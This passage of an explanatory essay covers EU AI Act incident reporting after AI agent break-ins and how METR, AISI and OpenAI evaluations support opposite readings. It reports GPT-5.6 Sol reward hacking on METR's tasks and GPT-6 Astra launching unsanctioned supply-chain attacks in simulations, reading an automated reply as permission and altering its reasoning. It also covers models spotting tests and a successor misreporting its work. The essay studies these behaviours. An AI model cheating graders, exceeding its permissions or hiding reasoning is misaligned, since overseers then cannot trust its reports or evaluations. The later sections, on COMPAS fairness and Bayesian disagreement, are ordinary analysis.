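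OpenAI has accepted part of the criticism. On September 5 it confirmed its role in the wiki episode, said it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such behaviour, and promised a framework within weeks. It published one on September 16, along with further cases of what it called misalignment. The framework is an internal procedure meant to speed up reporting. It is based on how a model behaved, so it can cover events like the wiki episode that the harm-based laws may miss. But a company's decision to publish a case does not determine whether the law required a report to the AI Office.

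### Does the Act cover a model that is still under test?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's break-ins happened during tests, and most of the Hugging Face agents ran on an unreleased research model. If the AI Act does not apply to such models, the definition of "serious" makes little difference to whether these events must be reported under it.

The argument for an exemption rests on the Act's wording. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The reporting duty applies to providers of general-purpose models, so on a literal reading a provider has no duty to report anything an unreleased research model does. Under Article 2, the Act also does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market.

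Article 2 makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather reliable data. Although the agents reached the internet, that definition doesn't fit well, because OpenAI meant its test to stay inside a sandbox.

On the opposing view, a company that sells powerful models must include its internal research in its risk assessment. Article 55 requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. Recital 115, in the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use". In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the Commission's plans similarly said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during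 internal research despite the exemptions.

The code supports the Commission's position. Signatories promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and the code's definition of a model includes the most advanced versions, even those with few or no safeguards. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to models the Act does not cover. It is also doubtful whether a separate research model is a "version" of anything on sale.

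Legal commentators see limits to the Act's exemption for models "before they are placed on the market." Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One difference may be that a few of the Hugging Face agents ran on a model already on sale, which makes the exemption hard to apply to them. The company would have a much better argument against reporting a break-in by unreleased models alone, even if the damage were worse.

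For such a break-in, the literal reading seems to fit the Act's wording better, though the Commission's reading seems closer to the purpose of the reporting duty. Only a court ruling on a challenge to a formal decision would settle which reading prevails. California avoids most of this difficulty because SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, even if the model never reaches a customer.

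### From information requests to possible proceedings

Both companies told the Commission about their July incidents before the incidents became public, according to officials in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Companies therefore already had to report serious incidents when the wiki and RubyGems activity occurred, but the Commission could not yet fine them for failing to.

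On September 1 the Commission confirmed that it had sent formal information requests to more than 30 AI providers, but it did not name them. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on October 9 that Virkkunen had named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients in an interview and had said that several Chinese companies also received binding requests. She later said the Commission had asked how the companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor those models after release.

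In the autumn, the Commission sent a second set of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic alone. According to ECO, Virkkunen said they were sent on a Friday in November, while Bloomberg dates the Commission's approach about the break-ins to October. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The question about numbers matters to the reporting dispute because a company that answers it has to list events it may have decided not to report, and the Commission can then judge for itself which were serious.

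The replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In December, Bloomberg cited anonymous sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month, though the decision could be delayed until January 2027. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers.

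Opening formal proceedings would not mean the Commission had found that either company broke the law. If it later did find a violation, it could fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Bloomberg, the case would concern whether the companies had properly assessed the risks of their internal research. The Commission could decide that without ruling on whether OpenAI should have reported the wiki or RubyGems events.

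## How can one evaluation result support opposite conclusions?

The reporting disputes concerned unplanned events and the wording of laws. An evaluation is planned and usually produces a number, but that number depends on what counts as a success, which somebody has to decide beforehand. Afterwards, somebody has to decide what it means if a test finds no effect, how far the result applies outside the test, and which of several possible statistics matters most. Two readers can agree on every entry in the record and still disagree on any of these points.

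### Does cheating count as success?

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that later ran some of the Hugging Face agents. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing, not how long it can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR gives the model software tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

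METR caught Sol reward hacking, which METR calls cheating, more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with such attempts:

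| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; far outside the test's reliable range |

The upper end of the middle row, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The estimates vary so much because the test has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so rescoring a few attempts can move the 50% point a long way. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

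Each treatment measures something different. If cheating counts as failure, the estimate shows how long a task the model can finish within the rules, which matters to a customer paying for working software. But the model might have been able to do some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability. If cheating counts as success, the estimate shows what the model can get past the scorer by any means. This matters to someone worried about agents that break rules, but a model that finds the answer to a 100-hour task by cheating has not shown that it can do 100 hours of work. Discarding the attempts can also skew the estimate. If Sol cheated mostly on tasks it would otherwise have failed, the remaining tasks are easier and the estimate is too high.

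A developer could argue that Sol was unexceptional by quoting the 11.3 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A regulator could instead quote the 270 hours as evidence of a sudden jump. METR accepted neither figure as a robust measurement, even though its rule for cheating was already in place. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so the conclusion depended partly on the developer's evidence.

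OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

The cheating can also be seen as a bad sign or a good one. METR counts it among Sol's undesirable tendencies, but finds some reassurance in how openly Sol misbehaved and in the fact that OpenAI noticed and reported other incidents. A company that catches these would probably also catch something worse. METR adds that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This is reasonable, but neither more nor less visible misbehaviour would then be enough to reassure METR. It thinks that finding out whether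 a model behaves better or only hides its misbehaviour better requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release does not provide.

### Two scores for the same customer-service conversation

Scoring methods can disagree just as widely when nobody suspects cheating. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares several on tau2-bench, a test in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. The agent can change a database of bookings or orders, and a written policy specifies which changes it may make. Im ran 90 tasks three times for each combination of two agent models and four sets of safeguards, producing 2,160 conversations.

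Native scoring, the test's own method, compares the final database and the agent's required actions with an answer prepared in advance. Companies usually have no prepared answer for a real customer, so many ask a second AI model to read the transcript and decide whether the agent did well. Im's AI judge made this decision without seeing the prepared answer or the policy.

Native scoring and the AI judge gave the same verdict on only 56.2% of the conversations. Im's counts imply that native scoring passed about 53% of them and the AI judge about 96%. The judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time, so its verdicts were not random. It was consistently lenient, passing 929 of the 1,007 conversations that native scoring failed.

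In one case, a customer asked the agent to cancel a reservation, which the policy did not allow. The agent cancelled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. Native scoring failed the agent because the database was wrong, while the judge passed it because the conversation looked fine.

To find out which method was right, two people labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing the automatic verdicts. They found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change. Native scoring had marked all 11 as failures, while the AI judge had passed them all. Giving the judge the policy made no difference, and it still passed 10 when it received full transcripts instead of shortened ones.

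A much simpler check also caught all 11. It used no AI model and checked only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one. But it missed 25 cases in which the agent was right to make a change but got its content or timing wrong. Native scoring failed 9 of the 55 conversations that the human labellers considered correct in every respect. Prepared answers can also be wrong, as Kirgis and colleagues found when they read the logs of a similar airline test.

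A stronger judge helped only partly. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 correct conversations. A company could therefore make its agent look much better or worse by changing the judge's instructions, even if the agent's behaviour stayed the same.

The human labels are also open to dispute. The two labellers, Im and a colleague from the same organisation, agreed on whether the agent had followed the policy in only 65% of cases. After they met to clarify the criterion, they agreed in 74%, not much more than would be expected by chance. The study's case against the AI judge is strongest for the forbidden changes, which are clearly visible in the database, and much weaker for policy compliance in general.

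A company that used the AI judge and a regulator that used native scoring would have records of the same conversations but read different parts of them. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) proposes recording several judgements separately, such as whether the agent completed the task, whether it complied with the policy and whether its output was risky. In the cancellation case, this would show that the customer got what they asked for and that the agent broke the rules to provide it. Reynolds tried the approach on only 18 test items, too few to show that it reduces disagreement.

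### What can a trial rule out when it finds no effect?

Some evaluations test people who are using a model, rather than the model alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) examined whether AI helps beginners acquire laboratory skills that someone could misuse. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and leading AI models with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

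The trial's main measure, chosen beforehand, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial found no significant effect on this measure, and a developer who reports this is correct.

A regulator who says the trial could not rule out an effect is also correct. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

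The interval is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, a ratio of about 2.1, which is still inside the interval. The trial therefore couldn't exclude the relative improvement they had planned for, although it clearly showed that far fewer than 40% of beginners succeeded with these models. The researchers calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

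The researchers later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that under the model the true value has a 95% chance of being in that range. The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This evidence makes a modest benefit more likely than none, but it deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers chose the combined analysis after low completion rates had become a problem.

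Neither slogan is enough to justify the decision each side might want to defend. If a developer wants to release one of these models without extra biological safeguards, "no significant effect" is weak support, because a small enough trial will usually miss even a large effect. The developer has to argue from the top of the interval that society could tolerate even a 2.6-fold increase in success at such tasks.

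A regulator who wants to require those safeguards needs a stronger argument than "an effect cannot be ruled out", which is true after almost any trial and would justify restricting almost anything. The regulator has to argue that an 85.5% chance of some benefit, probably a modest one, is enough to act on. Whether it is enough depends on the regulator's decision threshold, which depends on how much worse it would be to miss a danger than to impose a needless restriction.

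Both also have to be careful about generalizing from the trial. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to find their own materials, so their job was easier than a real attempt would be. But they were untrained, had only four hours' instruction in using AI, and for most of the trial used models released before August 2025. Newer models or more skilled users might do better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

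### From a test without safeguards to a released product

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it had run before the model's release. AISI titled its post "Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations". A supply-chain attack inserts malicious code into software that other people's programs depend on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs. Sol did so in only 6.3%, and an older model, GPT-5.5, never did.

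No real system was at risk. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) explains that a second AI model ran the simulation and could go back to an earlier point if, for example, Astra had noticed a mistake. AISI had switched off the cyberattack safeguards, which it thinks would probably have blocked much of Astra's behaviour.

To estimate the risk to customers from the 29.2% figure, a reader would need to know how often situations like the simulated one arise in real use, whether the model behaves the same way when the targets are real, and how often the safeguards stop its attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that such a situation arises once in 10,000 runs, that Astra attacks in 29.2% of those cases, as it did in the simulation, and that the safeguards stop 95% of its attacks. The result would be about 1.5 attacks per million runs. A developer could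 call that very rare, and a regulator could equally say that it means about 150 attacks a month if customers start 100 million runs a month.

AISI measured only how often Astra attacked in the simulation. The result shows that the underlying model will sometimes attack when nothing stops it, so the product's safety depends heavily on its safeguards. The result doesn't show that the released product attacks anyone in 29.2% of runs, or even in 0.1%. It is more directly relevant to places where the safeguards are off, as they were in OpenAI's own tests before the Hugging Face break-in.

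AISI says the main limitation of its results is uncertainty about whether Astra knew it was in a simulation. A model that suspects this might behave better because somebody is watching, or worse because nobody can get hurt. But according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, AISI also holds that the attacks were failures to follow instructions either way. This is a fair answer to the claim that the attacks didn't matter, but it doesn't show how often they would happen in real use.

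When AISI stated more explicitly that anything not on a list was out of bounds, the attacks became much rarer but did not stop. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A developer could see a more cautious model that needs clearer answers, while a regulator could see one that looks for an excuse to attack. AISI could test these interpretations by having the automated reply refuse permission and checking whether Astra attacked anyway.

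OpenAI concluded from its own tests that Astra is less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This seems to contradict AISI, but the two used different records. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the security company Socket, reports that OpenAI simulated 54,218 tasks of the kind its staff give to Codex, its coding agent. Astra's behaviour led to 34 of the more serious misalignment flags, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra could well be better behaved than Sol in everyday programming and worse when a hacking exercise gives it a reason to go further. Even in OpenAI's simulation, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

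If OpenAI's flags depend on the model's written reasoning, some of the decline in flags could also come from reasoning that reveals less. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in one OpenAI test, Astra followed instructions to alter its written reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol. The available figures can't show whether less revealing reasoning contributed to the decline. Six days after release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to state that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

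OpenAI has also acted on this kind of evidence. It cancelled the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after finding in its own tests that the model had problems staying in scope and telling users accurately what it had done.

A later AISI test raised a different extrapolation problem, because it measured whether models could carry out an attack they had been told to attempt. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra broke through a simulated company network in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its completed runs, while Sol never did. But a setup error had started the models further inside the network than AISI intended. The results are therefore good evidence of what the models can do once inside, but not of whether they could get in. A real attacker would also have to get past the product's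 safeguards and any defenders on watch.

### Which error rate makes a score fair?

OpenAI and AISI might have agreed if they had run the same tests. But in a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, both sides used the same data and still disagreed. COMPAS, developed by the company Northpointe, is a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime.

The news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them faced new charges within two years. *Machine Bias* (2016) argued that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants.

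Northpointe analyzed the same data and argued that a score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Of the people rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sets of figures are correct. Northpointe also knew the details of its secret scoring formula, but neither argument depended on them.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) why the two findings can occur together. Her argument uses four quantities for each group, with "flagged" meaning rated medium or high risk:

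- The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share flagged among those who do not reoffend.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share not flagged among those who do reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share who reoffend among those flagged.

In a group of *N* people, *Np* reoffend, and the tool flags *Np*(1 − FNR) of them correctly. The other *N*(1 − *p*) people do not reoffend, and the tool flags *N*(1 − *p*) × FPR of them wrongly. Among everyone flagged, the ratio of wrong to correct flags is (1 − PPV)/PPV, by the definition of PPV. So:

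(1 − PPV)/PPV = [(1 − *p*) × FPR] / [*p* × (1 − FNR)]

Solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

**FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

Suppose 60% of a tool's flags are correct (a PPV of 0.6) and it misses 35% of reoffenders (an FNR of 0.35) in each of two groups, but 50% of one group reoffends and 40% of the other. In a group of 1,000 with the 50% base rate, the tool flags 325 of the 500 people who reoffend. For 60% of its flags to be correct, it must also flag about 217 of the 500 who do not, a false positive rate of 43%. In a group of 1,000 with the 40% base rate, it flags 260 of the 400 who reoffend and about 173 of the 600 who do not, a false positive rate of 29%. People who would not reoffend are therefore more likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate, even though the PPV and FNR are the same in both groups.

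If base rates differ, an imperfect tool that correctly flags at least some people cannot have the same PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate in both groups. A designer can equalise two of them and let the third differ. In the example, the designer could bring both false positive rates to 29% and keep the PPV at 0.6, but the tool would then miss about 57% of reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate, up from 35%.

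The identity explains why Northpointe and ProPublica could both be right about the numbers, but it doesn't show that the whole gap in false positive rates in Florida was unavoidable. That gap was about 21 points, compared with 14 in the example. COMPAS missed 28% of the Black defendants who reoffended and 48% of the white defendants who did, which widened the gap.

The base rates may also be inaccurate, because the data record new charges rather than new crimes. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing. Matias Barenstein also found, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its data, which raised the overall base rate from about 36% to 45%. Correcting this changes the PPV but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's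 main finding still holds.

The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that flags dangerous AI runs. If the monitor has the same PPV and false negative rate for two products, but dangerous runs are more common in one, it will wrongly flag a larger share of that product's harmless runs. The developer could call the monitor equally reliable for both products, while a regulator could object that it treats their harmless users unequally.

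Choosing between the false positive rate and the PPV means deciding what the score is for and whose mistakes matter more, and more data of the same kind would not settle that. A defendant who will not reoffend has good reason to care about the false positive rate, because it is the chance of being wrongly flagged, while a judge who sees only the score has good reason to care about the PPV, because it shows how far to trust a flag.

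## Can readers with no bias reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence?

ProPublica and Northpointe accepted the same figures but disagreed about which of them mattered. Readers can also disagree about something more basic, such as whether a model is dangerous, even if they are honest, make no errors and have nothing to gain from either answer. They may start from different beliefs, interpret a result differently, or disagree about which mistake would be worse. The usual standard for reasoning from evidence is Bayes' rule, a probability formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives.

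### Different starting beliefs

Bayes' rule is simplest with odds. If a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, the odds are 1 to 9. This starting belief is the reader's prior. The reader then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the model is dangerous divided by the probability of seeing it if the model is safe:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

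Suppose an evaluation produces an alarming transcript. An engineer at the developer and an inspector from the regulator agree that a dangerous model would be four times as likely as a safe one to produce it. The engineer initially gives the model a 10% chance of being dangerous, so the transcript moves the odds of danger from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. The inspector starts at 50%, so the odds move from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. The engineer now thinks the model is probably safe and the inspector thinks it is probably dangerous, although both became more worried and neither made a mistake.

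A reader can have a prior without being biased. The engineer may have seen dozens of earlier models produce strange transcripts that turned out to be harmless, while the inspector may think the new model is too different from those for the comparison to help. They could have a useful argument about this, but they could not determine who was right from the transcript alone.

More evidence of the same strength would bring the two readers' estimates closer together. A second such transcript would raise them to 64% and 94%, and a third to 88% and 98%, but only if the transcripts are independent. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had been reading one another's messages, so their transcripts provided much less evidence about how the model behaves than 700 independent ones would have.

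### Different views of what a result means

Suppose the model passes a safety test. The engineer and the inspector both start out 50% confident that it is safe, and both think a safe model would pass 90% of the time. But the engineer thinks an unsafe model would pass only 20% of the time, while the inspector thinks it would recognise the test, behave well until it was over, and pass 95% of the time.

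In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 500 are safe, and 450 of those pass. The engineer expects 100 of the 500 unsafe models to pass too, so 450 of the 550 models that pass are safe, and the engineer's confidence that a passing model is safe rises from 50% to 82%. The inspector expects 475 of the unsafe models to pass, so only 450 of 925 are safe, and the inspector's confidence falls from 50% to 49%.

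More tests of this kind would widen their disagreement. If the tests were independent and neither reader changed these assumptions, then after ten passes in a row the engineer would be almost certain that the model was safe, while the inspector's confidence would have fallen to 37%.

Two people with opposing views can both rationally grow more confident after seeing the same evidence, although many psychologists have treated this as irrational. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) worked out when this is possible. They considered two people who agree about how the factors in a situation are connected and differ only in their priors. If the evidence depends only on the hypothesis in question, both people must move in the same direction because they share a likelihood ratio. The two can move in opposite directions if another factor also affects the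 evidence by a separate route.

In one example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is in the stronger position. Alice believes that Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob believes that Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is better.

In the safety test, the other factor is whether an unsafe model can recognise the test. Suppose the engineer and the inspector agree that an unsafe model always passes if it recognises the test and passes 20% of the time if it doesn't. The inspector's figure of 95% then implies a 94% chance that an unsafe model would recognise the test, while the engineer's figure of 20% implies no chance. A pass is evidence that the model is unsafe only for a reader who puts that chance above 87.5%. Assigning that high a chance is a strong claim about the model, and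 they could investigate it separately, for instance by asking the model to tell test scenarios from real ones.

Mixed evidence can have the same effect. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Both groups became more convinced of what they already believed. Jern and colleagues show that this could be rational if each person thinks that most experts disagree with them and that researchers' opinions can bias their results. Each person then has a reason to discount the unwelcome study. In their illustrative example, a supporter who starts 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime ends up at about 88%, and an opponent who starts at 20% ends up at about 12%.

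In an experiment closer to the AI incidents, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same description of a real breakdown that had been safely contained, and again both sides became more certain of their views. Jern and colleagues suggest that the supporters may have expected breakdowns in any plant and judged a plant by whether it contained them, while the opponents may have taken any breakdown as a sign of an unsafe plant. They say only that the experiments can't rule out this explanation, not that the participants reasoned this way.

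They also ran simulations to see how rare such cases are. They generated random problems in which another factor could affect the evidence, and gave two simulated reasoners different priors. The two moved further apart in 4.8% to 11.7% of trials, depending on the type of problem, so rational polarization was uncommon but not extremely rare, at least in these invented problems.

Real people follow the theory only loosely. Jern and colleagues gave 417 people a chart showing how common four diseases were, followed by two conflicting test results, and asked how confident they were about the type of disease. In one version, the correct response was to become more confident. The researchers also asked some participants which test was more likely to be accurate. Of these, 43% became more confident, compared with 22% in a control version where the correct response was to keep the same level of confidence.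 But among participants who weren't asked that question, the most common response was to become less confident. The researchers describe the results as qualified support for the theory.

Bayes' rule also limits how far a reader can use this defence. A reader who takes a pass as slightly bad news must take a failure as good news. The inspector expects 50 of the 500 safe models to fail but only 25 of the 500 unsafe ones, so a failure should raise the inspector's confidence that the model is safe from 50% to 67%. A regulator who would be more worried after either result is making an error, and so is a developer who would be reassured by either. METR's view of GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour is consistent with this rule, because METR did not also treat the absence of such misbehaviour as reassuring.

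Dorst's *Rational Polarization* describes the general rule behind this check. On the standard Bayesian account, a person's present belief has to match their estimate of what they will rationally believe later. So a company can't use Jern and colleagues' explanation as a defence if it can predict, before anyone opens the logs, that it will end up more confident in its model. Dorst argues that predictable polarization can be rational, but he has to give up the standard assumptions to do so.

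### The same estimate, different costs of error

Suppose the engineer and the inspector now agree that there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous. They still have to decide whether to pause its release. Let *p* be the probability of danger, *C* the loss from pausing a model that turns out to be safe, and *L* the loss from releasing one that turns out to be dangerous. For simplicity, assume that a correct decision causes no loss.

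If they pause, they pay *C* only if the model is safe, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If they release it, they pay *L* only if it is dangerous, so the expected cost is *pL*. Pausing is better when:

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *L*) > *C*, so they should pause when:

***p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)**

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If the inspector thinks that releasing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as pausing a safe one, the inspector's threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the engineer thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, the engineer's threshold is 50%. If both estimate a 30% chance that the model is dangerous, the inspector should pause the release and the engineer should go ahead.

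Some of this difference comes from which mistakes hurt each side. A developer that pauses needlessly loses sales and perhaps its lead over a competitor, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. A regulator may take the blame for allowing a dangerous product, but people who would have benefited from a product it delayed may never know what they missed. Both could estimate the danger accurately and still use a threshold that is wrong for society as a whole.

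The formula assumes only two options and that pausing removes all the danger. In practice there are often other options, such as releasing the model to a few customers or waiting a week for another test. Two readers with different thresholds may both accept one of these, even if they disagree about a full release.

### Can experts leave the values to someone else?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that experts can't establish the facts and leave executives or officials to decide how much evidence is enough. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that people would demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the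 chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. They should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. The same finding may inform several decisions with different stakes. For example, a batch of polio vaccine could be intended for children or for animals, and no single standard of acceptance would suit both.

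On Jeffrey's view, an evaluator should report only a probability, such as a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, without calling the model "safe" or "unsafe". This advice is useful, within limits, because it would let the engineer and the inspector see that they agree about the danger and disagree only about how bad each kind of mistake would be, which a verdict would hide.

But Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. The philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 by showing that scientists face inductive risk long before they reach a conclusion. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of the chemical dioxin and disagreed about which growths were cancerous. Somebody has to classify the borderline slides before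 anyone can calculate a cancer rate. A rule that counts doubtful growths as cancer will produce more false alarms but miss fewer real cancers.

METR faced a similar choice over how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. Douglas seems right that evaluators can't avoid such choices. But they can publish the result under each option, as METR did, so that readers with different values can see how much the result depends on the choice.

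### Why talking and more data may not produce agreement

Under certain conditions, the engineer and the inspector would have to settle their differences if they discussed them. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their revised probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

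The theorem is surprising because it doesn't require the two people to have seen the same evidence. Suppose both start with a 50% estimate of danger, and each reads a different half of the logs. Each half will either multiply the odds of danger by four or divide them by four. The engineer's half lowers the odds and the inspector's half raises them, so the engineer announces 20% and the inspector 80%. Each can work out from the other's estimate how the other half changed the odds. The two changes cancel out, so both return to 50% without exchanging any logs.

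Between a company and an authority, most of these conditions fail:

- **The same prior.** Staff at the two organisations often have different general beliefs about how often alarming behaviour turns out to be harmless. Some of this comes from different experience, which they could share, but some of it may not come from any evidence that they could show each other.
- **Common knowledge of each other's conclusions.** Neither side usually publishes a probability. OpenAI called the July attack "an outlier scenario", and the European Commission would say only that it was assessing the companies' answers. Nobody could work backwards from either statement to what its author had seen.
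- **Trust in each other's reasoning.** Aumann's proof also requires each side to know that the other revises its beliefs by the rules of probability. A company facing a possible fine has a reason to understate its worries, and an authority preparing a case has a reason to keep its own view private. Each has to allow for this, so even a number would tell them less than it does in the example.

A company and an authority can therefore disagree openly for months without either being irrational. The theorem is still useful as a checklist, because such a disagreement means at least one of its conditions has failed, and the remedy depends on which one.

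More shared data may not resolve the disagreement either. According to standard results, two people who see the same endless stream of informative evidence will eventually agree, whatever their priors, as long as neither has ruled out the truth. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) showed that this agreement depends on both people knowing exactly how the evidence relates to the truth. If they are even slightly unsure, a substantial disagreement can last forever.

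Suppose a model passes 97% of thousands of tests, and an engineer and an inspector both accept this figure. Before the tests, the engineer thought a pass rate of about 97% was three times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, while the inspector thought the reverse. If both started out 50% confident that the model was safe, the engineer will end up 75% confident and the inspector 25%. Another million tests would not bring them closer to agreement, because the tests would only confirm a figure they already accept.

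Acemoglu and colleagues give an example of reasonable doubt about what evidence means. Radioactive residue at one site in a country is strong evidence of a secret nuclear weapons programme, and residue at three sites would look like proof. But if inspectors find residue everywhere they look, they should start to suspect their instruments or the local geology. Similar doubt could apply to a model that passes every safety test. A few passes are reassuring, but thousands without a failure might mean that the test is too easy or that the model detects that it is being tested.

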